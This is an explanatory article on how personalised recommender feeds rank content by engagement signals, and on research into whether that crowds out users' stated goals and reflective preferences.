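# How personalised recommender systems can crowd out users' stated goals

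## What it means for a feed to crowd out a person's goals

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user from a collection too large to look through. Netflix uses one to suggest films, Amazon to suggest products, and TikTok, YouTube and Instagram to fill the feed of videos and posts that appears when someone opens the app. Most of these systems personalise their selections using what the company knows or infers about each user. Personalisation helps people find what they like, but it may also get in the way of things they have said they want to do, such as learning a language, following the local news or going to bed at eleven. A feed crowds out such a goal when the goal loses time, attention or commitment that it would otherwise have had.

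Suppose a woman has 90 free minutes in the evening. She wants to learn Spanish, and has told several people so, but she also likes football clips. She has time for both, and some evenings she does both. On other evenings she opens the app after dinner to watch a few clips and doesn't notice the time until half past ten, when it is too late to study.

### Feeds and signals

A feed is the ordered series of items that a recommender system puts on the screen. For the Spanish learner, it is the series of videos she swipes through. Because the feed is personalised, she gets goals from last night's matches, while her brother gets bread recipes on the same app. A non-personalised feed orders items without using a profile of the user, for example by showing the newest or most popular first.

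The EU's Digital Services Act, whose definitions appear in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions*, defines recommender systems broadly. The term covers any fully or partly automated system that an online platform uses to suggest information or to set its relative order or prominence, including in the results of a search the user started. Under this definition, a newest-first feed is also a recommender system, even though it isn't personalised.

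Engagement is measured behaviour on a service, such as watch time, clicks, likes, shares and return visits. If the learner watches a free kick for forty seconds and sends it to a friend, the service records both the watch time and the share. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains why companies rely on such measures. They may care about revenue, or about whether users are still happy with the app in a year, but they have no good way to connect a single video recommendation to either. Engagement gives them an immediate result for every post. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey that draws on the experience of people who work on large recommenders, defines engagement as behaviour thought to correlate with value to the user, the platform or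 somebody else. The definition leaves open how strong that correlation is and who gets the value.

Services use two kinds of signal. An implicit signal is behaviour that the system treats as a sign of interest, although the user did not intend it as one. For example, TikTok (2023) describes watching a longer video from beginning to end as a strong indicator of interest. An explicit signal is something the user does to tell the system a preference, such as pressing on a video and choosing "Not interested". A like falls somewhere between the two, since people press it on purpose but often for the sake of whoever posted the item. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, regard a like as better evidence than a click that the user values what they saw.

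Implicit signals dominate mainly because they far outnumber explicit ones. YouTube's researchers gave that reason in 2016 for training their system on completed watches rather than on the thumbs-up ratings and surveys they also had. TikTok uses signals like these to predict how likely a user is to finish, like, share or skip each candidate video, combines the predictions into a score, and shows the highest-scoring videos.

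### What people do, what they say and what they want on reflection

Economists infer a revealed preference from what a person chooses, and they find a stated preference by asking. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) cites Paul Samuelson's 1938 work for the idea that choosing one option over another indicates a preference for it. On Tuesday the Spanish learner watched thirty clips of football and one on irregular verbs, so by that standard she prefers football, but if someone asks what she would like to see more of, she says Spanish.

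Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, measured stated and revealed preferences in the same people, American social media users aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts from the same categories and divided ten coins among them, according to how much similar material they would want in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but showed no such preference while scrolling. The researchers wanted to interview people who had a gap between the two preferences, so they excluded four who showed none, and the final sample was only 20 people. The results therefore illustrate the gap well but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

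A reflective preference is what a person wants after considering their goals and their own past behaviour. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) describes a similar idea, "considered preferences", which are the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and sufficient self-control. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had earlier distinguished first-order desires, which people have spontaneously, from second-order desires, which they endorse when they step back. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, applies Frankfurt's distinction to feeds. Brown also gives the example of a lawyer who took up her career to please her parents and goes to work every day, but deeply wishes she were a painter. Someone who recorded only her behaviour would conclude that she wanted to practise law.

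It is tempting to treat what people say as if it were what they want on reflection, and Kim and colleagues do describe stated preferences as a proxy for it. The proxy can fail. A hurried answer to a survey may involve no more thought than a swipe. The learner might say "Spanish" because it sounds better than "football". She might also think the matter over properly and decide that Spanish was an enthusiasm left over from a holiday, and that after a day's work she would honestly rather watch the goals. In that case her behaviour was the better guide all along. (Why watching and clicking so often misreport what people want is a large question in its own right.)

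A stated goal is an aim that a person has expressed for their own time, learning or conduct. It differs from a taste in content, such as wanting more cookery or less politics. The coins in Kim and colleagues' study measured taste, which a feed could satisfy completely by showing better news. Learning Spanish also takes practice, much of it with the app closed, and a person can enjoy videos about Madrid for years without learning the language. A goal of stopping at eleven doesn't concern particular items, and a feed full of exactly the right videos may make it harder to meet. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* makes roughly this distinction. It uses "control" for a user's say over what the recommender shows and "agency" for control over the rest of the user's life, and gives the example of a recommender that helps someone with their education. A feed can therefore serve a stated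 goal, for example by showing the learner a good Spanish teacher she would never have searched for.

### Three forms of crowding out

The simplest form of crowding out is lost time. The learner meant to do half an hour of Spanish at nine but spent it watching clips. This time was lost from an activity outside the feed, and in principle the loss would show up in a diary or phone log.

A feed can also crowd out a goal by showing less content related to it, even if the user's screen time stays the same. Suppose someone learning Spanish follows three teachers on an app, and their lessons make up a quarter of what she sees. She watches football clips to the end but gives up on some of the lessons halfway, and after a few weeks the lessons have nearly disappeared from her feed. One man in the interview study *What Is Serendipity?* (2025) described something like this on X, formerly Twitter. He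 said he was trying to shape his profile around a different type of content, "but it just gets flooded with junk", and he eventually left the platform. This is one person's account, and we can't tell from it how much of the change was due to the ranking and how much to what people were posting.

In the third form, which is harder to observe, the person forgets the goal or gives it up. The evening's videos don't remind the learner about Spanish, she goes a week and then a month without studying it, and by spring she no longer thinks of herself as learning it. If she is asked in an April survey whether the app interferes with her goals, she will sincerely say no. Only a record of what she wanted in January would show the loss. Even with that record, not every dropped goal should count as damage, because people abandon goals for good reasons and sometimes find better ones in a feed. Brown cites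 the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended her more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. Brown counts this as a gain in self-understanding.

Crowding out differs from political filter bubbles and clinical addiction, though it shares some of their literature. Political filter bubbles concern the range of views that reach a person, and a feed could show the learner a balance of every party's arguments and still crowd out her Spanish practice. Clinical addiction is a disorder that a clinician diagnoses, but a person with no disorder can lose half an hour a night that she had meant for something else.

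### Four links to test

The claim that personalised feeds crowd out stated goals is a chain of four smaller claims:

1. The feed learns what interests the user.
2. Material matched to those interests raises the user's time on the service.
3. The extra use comes at the expense of goals the user has stated.
4. On reflection, the user would want it otherwise.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because any one can be true when the next is false. People who argue publicly about feeds often prove one claim and assume the rest.

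Testing whether a feed learns people's interests means comparing its predictions with what they then do. For any single item, the predictions are poorer than the apps' reputation suggests. In his 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan put the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. He argues that people are not that predictable and that the systems are accurate mainly in the aggregate. An app may still be able to fill the learner's evening without predicting which clip she will watch, as long as it predicts that she is much more likely to watch football than bread. It is less certain whether the app has found a lasting interest. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, imagines someone who reads everything about a serious illness for two weeks while doctors test a friend for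 it. The results are reassuring and both friends move on, but the feed may keep showing posts about the illness.

The ideal test of whether matching material to people raises use would randomly assign them to feeds that differ in personalisation and little else. Companies have run experiments that come fairly close. In 2020 Meta tried feeds ordered mostly by time, and *BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) reports that time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. But a feed ordered by time also stops favouring posts that are popular with everybody, so personalisation may not account for the whole drop. Other things also keep people watching. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* notes that researchers have found signs of habit and weak self-control in the use of broadcast television, which shows every viewer the same programme.

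Extra time on a feed does not necessarily come out of the time a user would have spent on a goal. Suppose the learner usually spends 30 of her 90 minutes on Spanish, 30 on clips and 30 on television, and a better-matched feed raises the clips to 50. If the extra 20 minutes come out of television, she still studies Spanish for 30 minutes. If they come out of Spanish, she loses two thirds of her study time. If she stays up later, she keeps her study time, and the extra clips interfere with a goal only if she had one about bedtime. Her total time on the app is the same in all three cases, so to tell them apart, someone would have to record her goals beforehand and then follow her whole evening, including the time away from her phone.

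Studies in which people deactivate their social media accounts give some idea of how they would otherwise spend the time. In a 2020 study by Allcott and colleagues, four weeks without social media led people to spend more time with others offline. Seeing friends is good, but it was not necessarily anyone's stated goal, and deactivation removes the entire service, not only the personalisation.

Minutes of use are also the wrong measure when lessons disappear from a user's feed, because she can lose them without spending any more time there. The evidence has to be a count of what the feed showed before and after, compared with what she had said she wanted from it.

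One way to judge whether the learner would want it otherwise is to look at what people choose for themselves in advance. Brown reports an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), who let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Without any incentive to do so, 78% set binding limits and were still using them in the final weeks, and the experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. This is fairly strong evidence that many people use their phones more than they would have planned to, but it does not isolate the effect of personalised feeds or show what people wanted the time for. A limit is also an imperfect record of what someone wants on reflection. If the learner sets one on New Year's Day and is still glad of it in March, there is little reason to doubt that she wants it. If she removes it on 9 January, she has made two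 contradictory choices, and an observer cannot tell from the choices alone which one was considered.

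## How a feed learns one person's interests and chooses what to show

When the Spanish learner opens her app, the service has to pick a few videos for her out of millions, almost instantly. Large services do this in stages. Quick calculations narrow the millions to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates, and a model that needs more computation predicts how she would react to the best of them. The software then combines those predictions into a score for each video and sorts by it. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes an early version of this design, with one model that generates candidates and another that ranks them. More recent accounts from Meta and X describe systems with more stages and much larger models, but a similar overall design.

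### Turning behaviour into numbers

The process starts with a log of what each person does. The code that X (2026) published for its "For You" feed fetches a user's recent likes, replies, shares and other actions. Meta tracks finer details, and lists some of them in *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* (updated June 2026), one of the "system cards" that describe its ranking systems for the public. These details include how often a person played videos with the sound on in the past week, how many reels (short videos) they viewed in the past 12 hours, and how long they spent on one author over the past 84 days. If the learner turns up the sound to hear the commentary on a goal, she gives Instagram a signal without meaning to.

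The software then represents each user and each item as a vector, a list of numbers. An older method, collaborative filtering, calculates these vectors from who watched what. If people who watched a clip of a free kick also tend to watch one of a penalty shoot-out, the two clips end up with similar vectors, even though nobody has labelled either as football.

Suppose each vector had only two numbers, the first for football and the second for Spanish. The vector is (0.9, 0.3) for the learner, (0.8, 0.0) for a free-kick clip and (0.1, 0.9) for a lesson on irregular verbs. The software measures the match by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results. The clip gets 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.0 = 0.72, and the lesson gets 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.36. Real vectors are longer (the small demonstration model that X released uses 256 numbers), and the numbers aren't labelled.

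Collaborative filtering has trouble with a lesson that a teacher uploaded this morning, because nobody has watched it yet. In an account of Instagram's Explore page, Meta's engineers describe a way round this, the "two-tower" model (Meta, 2023). One neural network turns facts about the user into a vector, and another does the same for the item. Training pulls a user's vector towards those of the items the user engages with, so a new lesson can get a sensible vector from its features alone. Those features have become richer. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief financial officer Susan Li said that a large language model now analyses every public Reels and Feed post on Instagram, on dimensions "from topics to tone".

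A single vector also represents some people poorly. Someone who likes both football and Spanish may end up with a vector halfway between the two and close to neither. Newer models therefore work from the sequence of a person's actions. *User Long-Term Multi-Interest Retrieval Model for Recommendation* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for the Chinese shopping service Taobao. One part processes up to 100 of the shopper's latest actions. Another sorts two years of actions by category and produces a separate long-term vector for each category the model predicts the shopper will want next.

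The long history helped the model find items that shoppers went on to choose. Those items were among the 500 it retrieved from a pool of tens of millions 6.02% of the time with the full history and 4.75% with half of it. In a three-week live test, adding the model to one of Taobao's mini-apps raised clicks by 5.54% and orders by 11.01%. So a model that misses the chosen item about 94% of the time can still raise orders substantially, which fits Narayanan's argument that these systems are accurate mainly in the aggregate. With a history this long, the lessons the learner watched in January could still affect her feed in June. But the model would use her Spanish vector only if it predicted that Spanish was among the categories she was likely to choose next.

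### From millions of videos to a hundred

Instagram Explore first gathers up to 1,500 photos and videos, then a light model cuts them to 100 and a heavier model ranks those, according to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, a card updated in June 2026. YouTube's 2016 system made a similar first cut. It treated the problem as classification, predicting which of millions of videos a person would watch next, and kept a few hundred, according to del Río's (2016) lecture slides, *deep neural networks for youtube recommendations*.

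The candidates come from several sources. Meta mixes trending posts, items near the user's vector, and items similar to ones the user has liked, saved or shared. X combines recent posts from accounts the user follows with posts from the rest of the platform whose vectors match the user's. To save time, Meta computes the item vectors in advance and only the user's vector in real time. It also saves time by using an approximate search, which doesn't compare the user's vector with every item's.

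The light model is fast because it computes the two vectors separately, but this prevents it from using facts about the pair, such as how this learner has responded to this teacher before. Meta's engineers say that such facts are usually the most powerful. They train the light model to predict which items the heavy model would rank near the top. A lesson that the heavy model would have ranked low is therefore likely to drop out before reaching it, and no later adjustment can bring that lesson back.

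### The ranking score

YouTube's 2016 ranker mainly predicted how long a person would watch a video. In his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan explains that YouTube had ranked by clicks until 2012, which had filled the site with clickbait thumbnails. According to The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), the engineers predicted watch time with weighted logistic regression. The model learns to distinguish videos people clicked from those they ignored, with each click weighted by the minutes watched. Say YouTube shows a video 1,000 times, and 20 people click and watch for five minutes each. The clicks count for 100 and the 980 ignored showings count for one each, so the model learns odds of 100/980, or about 0.102, close to the true average of 0.100 minutes per showing. The odds are a good estimate of expected watch time as long as clicks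 are rare.

Current systems predict many behaviours for each item. X's model estimates the probability of 15 actions, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on a post, following its author, and choosing "not interested". On Explore, Meta's predictions include whether a person will watch more than 95% of a video, save a post or reshare it. Both companies describe combining such predictions in a weighted sum:

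**ranking score = sum of (weight × predicted behaviour)**

The weights set how much a like counts relative to a minute of watching. Behaviour that suggests dislike lowers an item's score. X gives negative weights to blocking, muting and reporting, and Meta subtracts a term for the probability that the user will ask to see less.

Suppose the learner's app gives a weight of 1 to each expected minute of watching, 5 to a like and 10 to a share. The learner asked for Spanish by picking it from a list of topics when she joined. Tonight's candidates include a Spanish lesson and a football clip.

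| Predicted behaviour | Weight | Spanish lesson | Football clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes watched | 1 | 1.2 → 1.2 | 2.0 → 2.0 |
| Probability of a like | 5 | 0.10 → 0.5 | 0.08 → 0.4 |
| Probability of a share | 10 | 0.02 → 0.2 | 0.01 → 0.1 |
| **Ranking score** | | **1.9** | **2.5** |

The football clip ranks first because its extra 0.8 minutes of predicted watch time outweigh the lesson's higher predicted rates of likes and shares. With everything else unchanged, the weight on a like would have to rise from 5 to more than 35, or the weight on a share from 10 to more than 70, for the lesson to rank first. Her request for Spanish doesn't affect the result, because the formula has no term for it. If the formula had given the lesson a bonus of more than 0.6 for matching her request, the lesson would have ranked first.

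Sorting by score can also fill the top of the feed with one kind of video when the difference in scores is modest. If all her football clips score between 2.2 and 2.6 that evening and all the lessons between 1.6 and 1.9, every clip comes before every lesson, and she may have to swipe past forty clips to reach one. A system that divided the places in the feed in proportion to the scores would show her plenty of both.

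Some companies have used other formulas. Instagram (2020) described one that multiplies its terms:

**value = P(like)^a × (1 − P(not interested))^b**

Here P stands for probability, and the exponents a and b are weights. Taking logarithms turns this back into a weighted sum. The practical difference is that a post the user will almost certainly reject gets a value close to zero, however high the probability of a like.

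The companies choose the weights by experiment. Meta's engineers write that they want a trade-off that "maximizes our goals without hurting other important metrics". In one method, they choose a metric to raise and limit how far others may fall. An automated search then tests settings on live users, sometimes for more than a month. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) describes constant experiments of this kind on Instagram, including changes to the weight of a single prediction.

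Outsiders seldom see the weights. Twitter, now X, published some in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted the high weight on negative feedback, but warned that platforms change these numbers often. Social Media Today reports that X never kept that code up to date. When X published new code in January 2026, its owner, Elon Musk, promised monthly releases, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Wiedemann, in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considers the new version less transparent than it looks, because a trained model now controls the selection. The code shows that X multiplies the probability of a like by a weight, but not which posts the model will predict this particular learner will like.

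### Re-ordering and rules

The companies also apply fixed rules, so predicted behaviour alone doesn't determine the order. X applies most of its rules before it sorts. It first removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts, and posts containing words the user has muted. It then scores the remaining posts, lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, sorts the results, and makes a final check for deleted posts, spam and violence. Meta reorders posts after scoring them. It may move harmful material down the feed, and it also describes rules for variety, such as not showing posts by the same author one after another.

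Both of these variety rules concern authors, so the learner's forty football clips pass if they come from forty different accounts. Meta's engineers add that such rules help "to achieve better online engagement", so they seem to value variety at least partly because it keeps people interested. It would be simple at this stage to reserve every fifth place for a topic the user had requested, whatever it scored, but neither company lists such a rule.

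### New users and their first thousand videos

On the learner's first evening, the app had no history of hers to work from. Engineers call this the cold start problem. In 2020 Instagram showed very new users popular posts, then adapted to their first reactions. This can happen quickly because Meta retrains Explore's ranking models as often as every hour. A request for Spanish ought to be most useful at this point, because the app has almost no record of behaviour that could outweigh it.

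Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, estimated how much of a new user's feed reflects that user's interests. They had TikTok histories that 347 people had obtained under European data protection law and donated for research. They analysed the first 1,000 videos shown to each of the 220 people who had seen at least that many. TikTok doesn't mark which recommendations are personalised, so the researchers inferred this. They counted a video as personalised if it had certain links to the person's earlier history, such as a hashtag shared with one of the previous 50 videos the person had liked or watched to the end. They classed the rest as exploration, meaning that the app was trying something out.

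A little over half the videos met the test. Some would have done so by chance, because popular hashtags appear on many videos. When the researchers shuffled videos between users, about 20% still qualified. Allowing for these chance matches, they concluded that TikTok had used the user's interests to choose 30% to 50% of the first 1,000 videos. They also ran five automated accounts that watched, skipped, liked and followed with fixed probabilities. The share for these was 31%, before correcting for chance. Among the real users, the share rose over roughly the first 100 videos and then stayed fairly level. Part of that rise comes from the method, because the first videos have few earlier ones to match.

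The estimate is sensible, but hashtags only roughly indicate what a video is about. A Spanish lesson that shares no hashtags with earlier lessons could count as exploration even if TikTok chose it based on the learner's interests. The method also can't distinguish lasting interests from passing ones.

The researchers then compared the quarter of users with the most personalised feeds with the quarter with the least. The first group had liked 14% of their videos and the second 3%. Accounts the user followed supplied 30% of the videos in the first group and 2% in the second. The groups differed less in how much of a video they watched, averaging 93% and 84% of its length, and did not clearly differ in how often they skipped a video within a second. The researchers concluded that likes and follows are the main drivers of personalisation on TikTok. The comparison is partly circular because likes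 and follows were part of the test for whether a video was personalised, so liking more videos automatically gave later ones more chances to count as personalised. But the researchers also cite earlier work with automated accounts that found follows and likes to matter most.

None of this shows how well the personalised videos suited people. Franziska Roesner, one of the researchers, told UW News (2024) that users watched about 55% of videos to the end, and that the team had debated whether this was high or low. She said she didn't know whether people left once they had got what they wanted from a video or the recommendations weren't that good.

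### Meta's 2026 figures

Meta is more confident that its matching works. On a call with investors on 29 July 2026, Li said that global time spent on Instagram had grown by "double digits" from a year earlier, largely because of better recommendations in Feed and Reels. Time spent on Facebook video rose by 9%. The year before, Mark Zuckerberg had credited better AI recommendations with increasing time spent by 6% on Instagram and 5% on Facebook in the quarter, Axios reported in *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat* (2025).

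These are Meta's own explanations to its shareholders. Li described no comparison group for the year's growth, and total time spent worldwide can also rise because more people use the app. Meta had also released a model that draws on a deeper history of each user, which Li called its largest single ranking improvement to Reels so far. It raised the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15%. If this was the largest single improvement, the year's growth probably came from many small ones, along with whatever else changed, although sessions and time are different measures and can't be compared directly.

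Li also said the new model had done particularly well on reshares and time spent, and called both strong indicators of a better match between content and user. By that standard, Meta would count football clips as a better match if the learner watched them during the time meant for Spanish.

### Where a stated goal could enter

On the same call, Zuckerberg said that language models give Meta's systems a deeper understanding of people's interests and of "what their goals are when they're using our apps". A feed can favour beginners' Spanish lessons only if its software can recognise them, and a language model that analyses every post can do that much better than a list of hashtags. But the system also needs evidence that this user wants lessons. If it infers her goals from the football she watches, it will treat football as her goal.

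The inputs that Meta has published are nearly all behaviour of this kind. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* lists a prediction of how likely a person is to "enjoy" a post, based on whether they like, comment on or reshare it, how long they spend on it, and what type of media it is. The card for Instagram's feed recommendations includes an unusual prediction of how informative a post is, which Meta bases purely on a language model's judgement of the content. That could help a good Spanish lesson get recommended, but it would help a good documentary about bread just as much.

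Users can make some requests of the system directly. X's code retrieves the topics a user follows and lists topics as one source of candidate posts, so a request for Spanish could help get a lesson among the candidates. The ranking model then uses the user's engagement history and the posts themselves to predict what the user will do, and it ranks the lesson on those predictions like any other post. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* explains that pressing "Show more" on a Facebook video temporarily raises the ranking score of similar videos. Instagram now lets people write requests in their own words. These controls all concern the kind of content a person wants to see, and experiments can test how well they work.

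The learner's other goal, going to bed at eleven, has no topic. The closest predictions in Meta's cards are about whether she will keep going. For recommended posts, Meta predicts how likely she is to scroll to the next one and how long she will spend in Reels after opening a video from her feed. Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*, the card for the Reels feed, lists predictions about watching, sharing and commenting but none about stopping. Meta says the cards cover only some of its significant predictions, so there may be others. Given the inputs Meta lists, its prediction at 10:55 that she will scroll on would be the same whether she had meant to stop at eleven or at one.

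## Why watching and clicking misreport what people want

If the learner is still scrolling at 10:55, the app's software treats that as a sign that she likes what she sees. She may, but she may also have stopped enjoying it at 10:30 and be watching the next clip only because it started.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a company in this position to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will move it away. Refilling the bowl would be fine if the guest had finished a bowl of salad, but the host sees an empty bowl in both cases.

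The researchers assume that the company wants only to make its users happy. They do this to show that even such a company can make users worse off if it judges their happiness by how long they stay.

### A user with two selves

In their model, each user has an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. The researchers treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. Three numbers describe the content of a feed:

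- **v, its value:** the average benefit the reflective self gets from an item while it is still interested.
- **q, its span:** the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants to continue.
- **p, its "moreishness":** the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop.

A fourth number, W, is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes. For the learner, that might be a minute of Spanish practice.

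A session then has two parts. At first the reflective self is interested. This part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of v − W. Eventually the reflective self has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This overrun lasts p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of them costs W, because she gets nothing more from the clips and is still giving up her Spanish. Adding the two parts together gives:

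**session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)**

**utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)**

If the utility would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app, and both numbers are zero.

### Chips and salad

Suppose W = 1 and the learner's feed starts with v = 2, q = 0.8 and p = 0. She watches five items on average and gets a utility of 5. The company then tests two changes. One makes the clips harder to stop watching. The other adds material that holds her considered interest for longer.

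| | Original feed | More like chips | More like salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value, v | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Span, q | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| Moreishness, p | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Items she wants to watch | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Items she watches on impulse | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Session length** | **5** | **8** | **8** |
| **Utility** | **5** | **2** | **8** |

Both changes lengthen her sessions from five items to eight, so the company can't distinguish them with its test. But the first cuts her utility from 5 to 2, while the second raises it to 8.

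If the company keeps increasing p, her sessions reach ten items at p = 5/6, where her utility is zero. Beyond that point she stops using the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the feed that maximises session length leaves the user with no benefit. The company would see engagement rise steadily until the user suddenly quit. The researchers think this may explain why people who announce that they are deleting an account are often its heaviest users.

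Making a feed more moreish can also help the user, because a clip that is hard to leave may be more enjoyable. If v = 2 + p, the learner's sessions lengthen to about six items as p rises to 0.55, and her utility climbs from 5 to a peak of about 6.5. Beyond that point, her sessions keep getting longer, reaching between 14 and 15 items at p = 0.90, but her utility falls to zero.

Engagement can be misleading even when nobody acts on impulse. A teacher might spread one explanation of irregular verbs over a long series of videos. If this raises the span q from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowers the value v from 2 to 1.4, the learner watches ten videos instead of five and her utility falls from 5 to 4. The researchers prove that whenever the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best feed, it must be either more moreish than the best feed or both longer in span and lower in value.

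A company can safely maximise engagement if none of its content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. Suppose moreishness (p) never exceeds 0.05, value (v) stays within 0.02 of 2, and the best possible feed would hold the learner for five items. By the paper's formula, the most engaging feed would then lower her utility by at most about 0.3, from around 5.

In the model, lessons could also disappear from a feed. When a company mixes two kinds of content, the mixture's p, q and v are weighted averages of the values for each kind. For example, a company could add lessons with v = 3, q = 0.8 and p = 0 to the moreish clips from the table. Lessons alone give sessions of 5 items and a utility of 10, an even mixture gives 5.6 items and a utility of 6.9, and clips alone give 8 items and a utility of 2. A company that maximised session length would drop the lessons, although the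 learner gets five times as much utility from them as from the clips.

These numbers are illustrative, and the paper doesn't estimate p, q or v for any real service. The model also assumes that people judge accurately, on average, how much a visit will be worth to them. Someone who underestimates the overrun would keep opening the app long after the model predicts she would quit, so the harm could be greater than the formulas imply. The most disputable assumption is that only the reflective self's preferences count.

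### Inferring the state of mind behind an act

More records of session length would not help the company in the table, since both changes produce the same sessions. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) generalises this point. Companies predict an act, such as a click, when they hope to learn about a mental state, such as a preference. More data can improve the prediction, but inferring the mental state from the act also requires some understanding of how the state leads to the act.

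Inferring what people want from their behaviour has been compared to using sonar. A submarine's equipment records how long a sound takes to return. To turn that time into a distance, the crew needs to know how fast sound travels through water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity. Behaviour also needs interpreting, but this is easy to miss because a click already seems to mean "I like this".

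An example from medicine suggests what the extra step would involve. Studies suggest that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. Yet as far as Kleinberg et al. know, developers who train software on radiologists' diagnoses typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working. For the learner, the equivalent facts would include the time of night, how long she had been scrolling, and whether she chose the clip or autoplay started it. A clip she searched for at seven is better evidence of what she likes than one that autoplay started at 10:50.

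Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, also argue that the technology is accurate enough and that the problem is the behaviour it learns from. An audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, described in *The Inversion Problem*, supports this. Facebook's Feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of a different race in the United States, or of a different religion in India, even after the researchers controlled for users' interest in the content. When asked, users valued these posts about as much as posts from friends of their own race or religion. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, which people use more deliberately, did not show the same pattern. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure also seemed to increase the bias. These results suggest that Feed had learned a bias from users' hasty choices that the users did not endorse.

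*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) suggests why such errors might lean in one direction. Fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and more consistent from person to person, so software that learns to predict behaviour will learn most about those reactions. Lerman calls the result functional misalignment, a structural mismatch between what a system optimises and "what people want, need or value". It can arise without a fault or bad intention, because the system is doing what its designers built it to do. Lerman adds that feeds then learn from behaviour they have influenced, and that the effects accumulate across millions of users.

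The paper uses this account to explain political polarisation and poor mental health among teenagers, although Lerman acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes the latter. The paper is theoretical and has no new data, and showing that such different problems share one cause would take a great deal of evidence. The claim about fast reactions is easier to test. A company could compare how well its models predict what people watch with how well they predict the ratings the same people give the next day.

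### What users of Twitter and X said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked people whether they wanted the posts that Twitter's ranking chose for them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline and covered the page so the person couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and, for each tweet, asked whether the person wanted to see more like it. People could answer yes, no or indifferent.

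Overall, people rated the ranked tweets very slightly higher than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (0.2 is conventionally considered small). But they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the newest political tweets. The ranked political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked timeline than with the newest tweets first. Yet participants in the study rated the ranked timeline only slightly better overall, and worse for politics. This would make sense if political tweets kept people reading without being worth much to them, and many of the other tweets were closer to the opposite, but the study didn't measure how much a tweet made people want to keep reading. Its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter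 users in general. They also judged tweets one at a time, and someone could want to see every tweet in a timeline and still regret spending an hour on it.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the feeds of 715 American users of X with the users' broader values. They collected the feeds in September and October 2024 and had a language model label which values each post expressed, from a standard list of 19 that includes tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. Users' own values correlated with those in posts from the accounts they followed, at 0.30 on average. But among those same posts, the ranking tended to promote ones that expressed values the user cared about less, with a correlation of −0.15.

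Likes and reposts matched people's values much better than replies did. The correlations for likes and reposts ranged from 0.22 to 0.41. For replies, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats, perhaps because people often reply to posts they disagree with. In the weights Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect that the system learns from these arguments and shows people more of them.

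The researchers say this explanation still needs a causal test. The evidence about replies is thin, because the researchers could analyse the values of only 961 acts of engagement, from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, so about 65 of those acts would be replies. In a second study, the feed again ran against Democrats' values but very slightly matched Republicans' values. If the explanation is right, a company could bring its feed closer to people's values by giving replies less weight, while still learning from behaviour.

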